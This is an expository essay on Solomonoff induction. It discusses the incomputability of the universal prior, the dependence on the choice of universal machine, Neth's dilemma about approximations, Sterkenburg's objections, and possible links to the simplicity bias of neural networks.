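Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, calls a method complete if it eventually finds every regularity that helps with prediction. By the diagonal argument, no computable method is complete, so a complete method must be incomputable. He calls this incomputability desirable. A computable method will always miss some regularities, however long it runs, while an approximation to M gets ever closer to the smallest possible error as it searches longer for programs. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, describe incomputability as the prior's main drawback.

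Solomonoff concedes that nobody can know how close an approximation is to M, but he thinks practical prediction rarely requires knowing this. It requires an estimate of how well the current models will predict new data, a method of searching for better models, and a quick way to compare them. He suggests making the estimate by cross-validation, which means fitting models to one part of the data and testing them on the rest. He compares models by adding each model's length in bits to its logarithmic loss on the data, with lower scores being better. A 20-bit model that loses 500 bits scores 520, and a 60-bit model that loses 400 scores 460. The longer model's score is 60 bits lower, so it gets 2^60 times the weight of the shorter one. With limited time, a forecaster should look for the set of models with the greatest total weight.

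Solomonoff's assurance holds for a single forecast that someone can keep improving, but not for a predictor that must answer before each new symbol, because the diagonal argument applies again to any predictor with a computable stopping rule. Cross-validation works equally well for predictors unrelated to M, so it gives no reason to prefer those that approximate M.

Sterkenburg compares the gold standard to ideal epistemology, which Jennifer Carr defended in 2021. Ideal epistemology looks for norms of rationality that people can approximate but never fully meet. For example, nobody's beliefs are free of contradiction, but someone who finds a contradiction can remove it. M gives less guidance than the norm of consistency does, because when two predictors disagree about the next symbol, there is in general no way to find out which is closer to M's forecast.

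### The choice of universal machine

Anyone who wants to use M as an ideal has to say which universal machine defines it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates why with a run of zeros. Most people would expect another zero, and in ordinary programming languages a program that prints only zeros is very short. But in a suitably designed language, a program that prints ten zeros and then ones is shorter than one that prints only zeros.

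This is a version of a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the vocabulary we start with.

To see how much the machine matters, suppose that an ordinary machine U assigns a probability of 1/20 to output that starts with ten zeros, and that nearly all of this comes from programs that keep printing zeros. Another machine, G, first reads one extra symbol. If the symbol is 0, G prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and if it is 1, G runs U on the rest of the input.

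| | U | G |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ten zeros | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Forecast for an eleventh zero | nearly 1 | about 0.05 |
| Total loss after ten zeros | 4.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Total loss after eleven zeros | 4.3 bits | 5.3 bits |

If the eleventh symbol is a zero, G's odd program is ruled out, and the two machines give the same forecasts from then on. On any data, G's total loss is at most one bit greater than U's. Kolmogorov had this kind of bound in mind when he called complexity "almost invariant", in a passage that the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* quotes. But after exactly ten zeros, U and G give opposite forecasts, even though both machines are universal.

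Some defenders look for a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest assembly language, the low-level code of real processors, as a fairly unbiased choice. A programmer can invent a language in which a single command prints a long, complex string, but translating the program into assembly code requires spelling out the string in full. This is a good reply to anyone who hides a million arbitrary bits in the language, but a weak reply to G, because "ten zeros, then ones" takes only a few instructions on any processor. Neth describes their search for a natural machine as inconclusive.

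Solomonoff writes that he long considered the dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw. He gave up looking for an objective machine when he thought he had found one and realised he had no use for it. The choice of machine lets a forecaster include what they already know. He compares a doctor who relies on textbooks alone with one who also draws on experience with patients. The first is easier to defend in court, but Solomonoff would rather be treated by the second.

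On this view, G is a bad choice for predicting emeralds because it conflicts with what we know about gemstones. This is sensible advice for a statistician, but it weakens the claim that M solves the problem of induction, because the prior again rests on earlier knowledge, which is what needed to be justified.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders who want M to be objective usually appeal to the long run. All versions of M dominate one another, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, any two of them (after normalisation) will almost surely come to agree, even about the distant future. When critics object that M is incomputable, defenders point to computable approximations. Neth accepts each reply for the sake of argument and claims that they cannot be combined. His argument has four premises:

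1. An approximation that people can use has to be a computable probability measure.
2. Every computable probability measure gives probability 0 to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, so one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out.
4. The convergence theorem guarantees agreement only between measures that give probability 0 to the same events.

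Two computable approximations to M may therefore disagree forever. A defender of M must either give up guaranteed convergence, which makes the choice of machine matter even in the long run, or give up the approximations, which leaves M with no practical use.

Neth's reasons for the first premise are that people have to be able to calculate the probabilities they act on, and that anyone whose probabilities violate the usual laws can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The second premise follows from Putnam's diagonal argument, since a computable predictor gives probability 0 to the whole sequence constructed to defeat it.

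For the third premise, Neth uses a predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip. Its adversarial sequence under his rule is all zeros. A different computable predictor can give that sequence a positive probability, for example by giving half its weight to the fair coin and half to a source that prints only zeros. After ten zeros, the second predictor gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the hypothesis that all remaining symbols are zeros. The coin predictor still gives this hypothesis probability 0, so their disagreement grows with every further zero.

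Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that this is a general risk. If one measure gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability 0, it also gives positive probability to *polarisation*, in which the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to 1. In the example, the mixed predictor initially gives polarisation probability 1/2, while the coin predictor gives probability 1 to the two coming to agree.

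Neither predictor looks much like an approximation to M, but time-limited versions of M can disagree in the same way. A version with a short time limit has a computable adversarial sequence, on which it never does better than guessing. A version with a long enough limit will include a program that prints this sequence, so it will learn the sequence.

Neth considers two replies from defenders of Solomonoff induction. They could admit only approximations that exclude the same sequences. This would guarantee convergence, but only by ruling out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. Or they could say that M is their real prior and that they use the approximations only to calculate with it, as one uses 3.14159 for π. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since it can presumably represent and act on only a computable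 one. The comparison with π also fails, because approximations to M have no computable error bound.

A defender has a partial answer that uses only ordinary mixtures. Suppose two people use computable predictors p and q, and one switches to ¾p + ¼q while the other switches to ¼p + ¾q. Both new predictors are computable and give probability 0 to exactly the same events, so their predictions will almost surely converge. Switching adds less than half a bit to each person's loss compared with their old predictor. People who know about each other's methods can therefore secure agreement with little extra loss. But no computable mixture includes every computable predictor, so someone with a new method may still disagree with all of them forever.

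The dilemma affects those who want a prior to be objective, universal and usable at once. It does not affect Solomonoff's later position. He used approximations and came to welcome the influence of prior knowledge, so he did not need different versions to converge. Neth says that his argument also raises no new problem for Bayesians who regard priors as personal.

### Sterkenburg's objections to M as a target

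Sterkenburg distinguishes whether machine learning research is moving towards M from whether it should be. Some researchers may have been trying to approximate M, but he treats that as a question about their psychology.

He thinks it is meaningless to describe the field as approaching M, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some universal machine and some limits. Laplace's rule, for example, counts as one for a machine with a built-in delay. If the first input symbol is 0, the machine uses the remaining coin flips to generate a sequence with the probabilities of Laplace's rule. If it is 1, the machine waits for a trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal, but an approximation that stops after a trillion steps finds only Laplace's rule.

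A defender can reply that we should fix the machine before we look at the method. Without the delay, a short search would find the program for 010101… and do much better than Laplace's rule on that sequence. But the theory gives no reason to reject the delay. On any data, the full prior for the delayed machine loses at most one bit more than the ordinary M, so the two are almost equally good as ideals. Their approximations at a trillion steps, however, may have nothing in common. Sterkenburg points out that universality is an equally good reason to choose any version of M. Any argument for one machine over another must rest on something else, and he suspects it will amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias, a set of assumptions about which patterns are likely.

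His main objection to M as a goal for researchers is that it gives them no way to rank approximations over the short term. The best defense is Solomonoff's total weight, which anyone can calculate and which measures, for a fixed machine, how well the models found so far describe the data. But finding more weight may move the forecast away from M's, because the next program may favor an outcome that the forecast already rates as more likely than M does. The total also depends on the machine, so two researchers with different machines may rank the same approximations differently.

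Sterkenburg adds that every computable approximation loses universal reliability, the one property that made M attractive. Defenders can reply that a good approximation keeps a weaker version of it. Whatever the data, the cumulative log loss of an equally weighted mixture of a million programs is at most 20 bits more than that of the best program among them. But this guarantee holds for any million hypotheses, whether or not they were chosen with M in mind.

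Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether we needed so much mathematics for that. The mathematics does at least show how much including them adds to the loss. Suppose someone adds 1,000 new hypotheses to a mixture and divides half the total weight equally among them. Each old hypothesis takes an extra penalty of one bit, and each new one starts with a penalty of about 11 bits. Adding hypotheses therefore increases the loss only slightly, though it may require much more computing time. Sterkenburg would rather have researchers accept that every computable method has an inductive bias and think hard about which bias suits their problem.

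### M as a standard of comparison

These difficulties are much less serious when M is only a benchmark. Switching to the delayed machine, which made the approximations useless, changes M's total loss by at most a fixed number of bits. Neth's dilemma does not arise, because nobody has to predict with an approximation.

The incomputability of M still limits its use as a benchmark, because we can sometimes show that a predictor is much worse than M, but in general we cannot show that it is close. We can compute rising lower bounds on M(x), which give falling upper bounds on M's loss. Suppose a predictor has lost 300,000 bits on a million symbols, and someone finds a 5,000-bit program that prints them all. M loses at most 5,000 bits on these data, so the predictor is at least 295,000 bits worse. If nobody finds such a program, the predictor may still be far worse than M, since a short program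 may exist that nobody has found.

M can also help explain why a method fails. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss Patrick Maher's system of inductive logic, which agrees with Laplace's rule in their example. Suppose there are a million ravens and the first 1,000 we see are all black. Laplace's rule gives the hypothesis that all million are black a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Under M, this probability tends to 1 as more black ravens appear, because the program that prints only ones (a one stands for a black raven) has a positive weight from the start. Laplace's rule spreads its weight evenly over all possible proportions of black ravens, so a proportion of exactly 100 per cent has zero weight.

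The remedy is computable. If we give half the weight to "all ravens are black" and half to Laplace's rule, the probability that all ravens are black is about 99.9 per cent after 1,000 black ravens. But we might also want to include "no ravens are black" or "exactly half are black", and it is unclear where to stop. M removes the need to choose by giving positive weight to every computable proportion. The raven example is the best reply to the complaint that "include many hypotheses" is empty advice, since a published system of inductive logic went wrong by not following it. Still, Rathmanner and Hutter reject the figure of 0.1 per cent because it conflicts with common sense and scientific practice, so they did not need M to notice the problem.

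This kind of benchmark also has a philosophical use. Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but he hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Sterkenburg sees a similar idea in M's loss bound against computable predictors, and considers this version more promising than Reichenbach's, which dealt only with frequencies. The bound justifies M as a benchmark, but it does not justify any method that people can use.

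### M as a proof of possibility

M shows that a single assignment of probabilities can learn every computable pattern, so open-ended learning is coherent in that sense. This result holds whichever machine is used to define M, and the objections about approximation don't affect it.

*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* compares Solomonoff induction to early ideas about computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanical device could play chess well. Claude Shannon later described how a machine could do it with an unreasonable amount of computing power, which clarified the problem long before strong chess programs existed. One reader objected in the comments that Solomonoff induction requires infinite computing power, not just an absurdly large amount.

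The objection is sound. Chess has finitely many positions, so an exhaustive search would eventually finish, but Putnam's argument rules out any program that learns all computable patterns. M is therefore proof that a universal prior can exist, but not that a machine could use one. Sterkenburg objects to treating M as the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, because one could just as well say that it fails both. It is not computable, and it learns more than the computable patterns that the other condition requires. He argues that if both conditions are requirements, we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method.

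A mixture over all computable measures is a simpler construction that would also serve as the proof, since it learns the same patterns. The universality that either mixture proves possible has limits. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes an alien who claims to have a device that decides the truth of any statement in some powerful logic. Alfred Tarski proved that such a logic cannot define its own truth. A version of Solomonoff induction built on the same logic would therefore have no hypothesis that describes the device, and would give the alien's claim probability 0. Most people would consider the claim very unlikely without ruling it out. A stronger logic could describe this device, but not one that decides the truth of the stronger logic's own statements.

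### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Researchers have recently disagreed about whether M can help to explain how real systems such as neural networks learn. Large networks often predict new data well even though they could fit the training data in many other ways, and classical learning theory has trouble explaining why. Mingard and colleagues hope that the bias they found in untrained networks will help to explain it, but Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory can add much.

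The networks compute Boolean functions, which turn a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. With seven inputs, such a function is a table of 128 entries, and there are 2^128 possible tables. If all tables were equally probable, knowing 100 entries would not help predict the other 28. With random network weights, however, the probability of a table roughly follows 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is the Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for tables with many repeated patterns. If real data are also mostly simple in this sense, this bias towards simple tables would help to explain why the networks generalise.

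M's loss bound shows how this could work. Suppose a table with 128 entries has probability 2^(−20) under the initial distribution. A Bayesian predictor that starts from this distribution and sees the entries one by one will have a total loss of at most 20 bits, so it will guess at most 20 entries wrong. If training acts roughly like Bayesian updating, the network should do about as well.

Mingard and colleagues consider their distribution qualitatively similar to Solomonoff induction because it also includes all hypotheses and gives exponentially more weight to simple ones. They suggest that theorems about the optimality of Solomonoff induction may be worth exploring further. Sterkenburg acknowledges that they word this cautiously, and he thinks coding theory may help researchers analyse the bias. But he rejects the step from one compressor to a universal measure of simplicity.

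The best evidence for the wider interpretation is that, according to Mingard and colleagues, the result hardly depends on how they sample the weights and is similar under other complexity measures. This makes it unlikely that the bias is an artefact of one compressor. But any measure that researchers can calculate is computable, so agreement among several does not show that the networks favour everything with a short program.

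The details of the example support Sterkenburg. Including all hypotheses does not explain the learning here, because the uniform distribution over the 2^128 tables also includes them all, yet learns nothing. The bound of 20 wrong guesses comes from the probability that the network assigns to a particular table, and the proof does not involve Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is also poorly defined for such small objects, because changing the universal machine can shift it by more than the table's 128 bits.

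Sterkenburg has a more general reason to doubt that simplicity explains M's success. He proved that universal machines yield the same set of universal priors when their random input comes from biased coin flips, such as flips that give a 1 with probability 0.9, instead of fair ones. The usual argument for simplicity is that fair flips are more likely to produce short programs, which therefore get more weight. With the biased flips, ten ones in a row have a probability of about 0.35 and three zeros have a probability of 0.001, so a longer program can have more weight than a shorter one. The guarantees remain the same because they depend on dominance, not on how one describes the prior. A defender can correctly reply that any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must give most of them very little weight, but this does not determine which hypotheses get the most.

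Tests on larger tables could show whether the networks' bias resembles Solomonoff's or only that of a compressor. With 20 inputs, a table has about a million entries, and a 1,000-bit program can fill it with pseudorandom symbols that a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten. M's total loss on this table would be at most about 1,000 bits, plus the constant for the machine. A distribution that follows 2^(−K̃) would give the table almost as low a probability as a table of coin flips, and a network with that bias would need to be trained on nearly every entry to learn the table.
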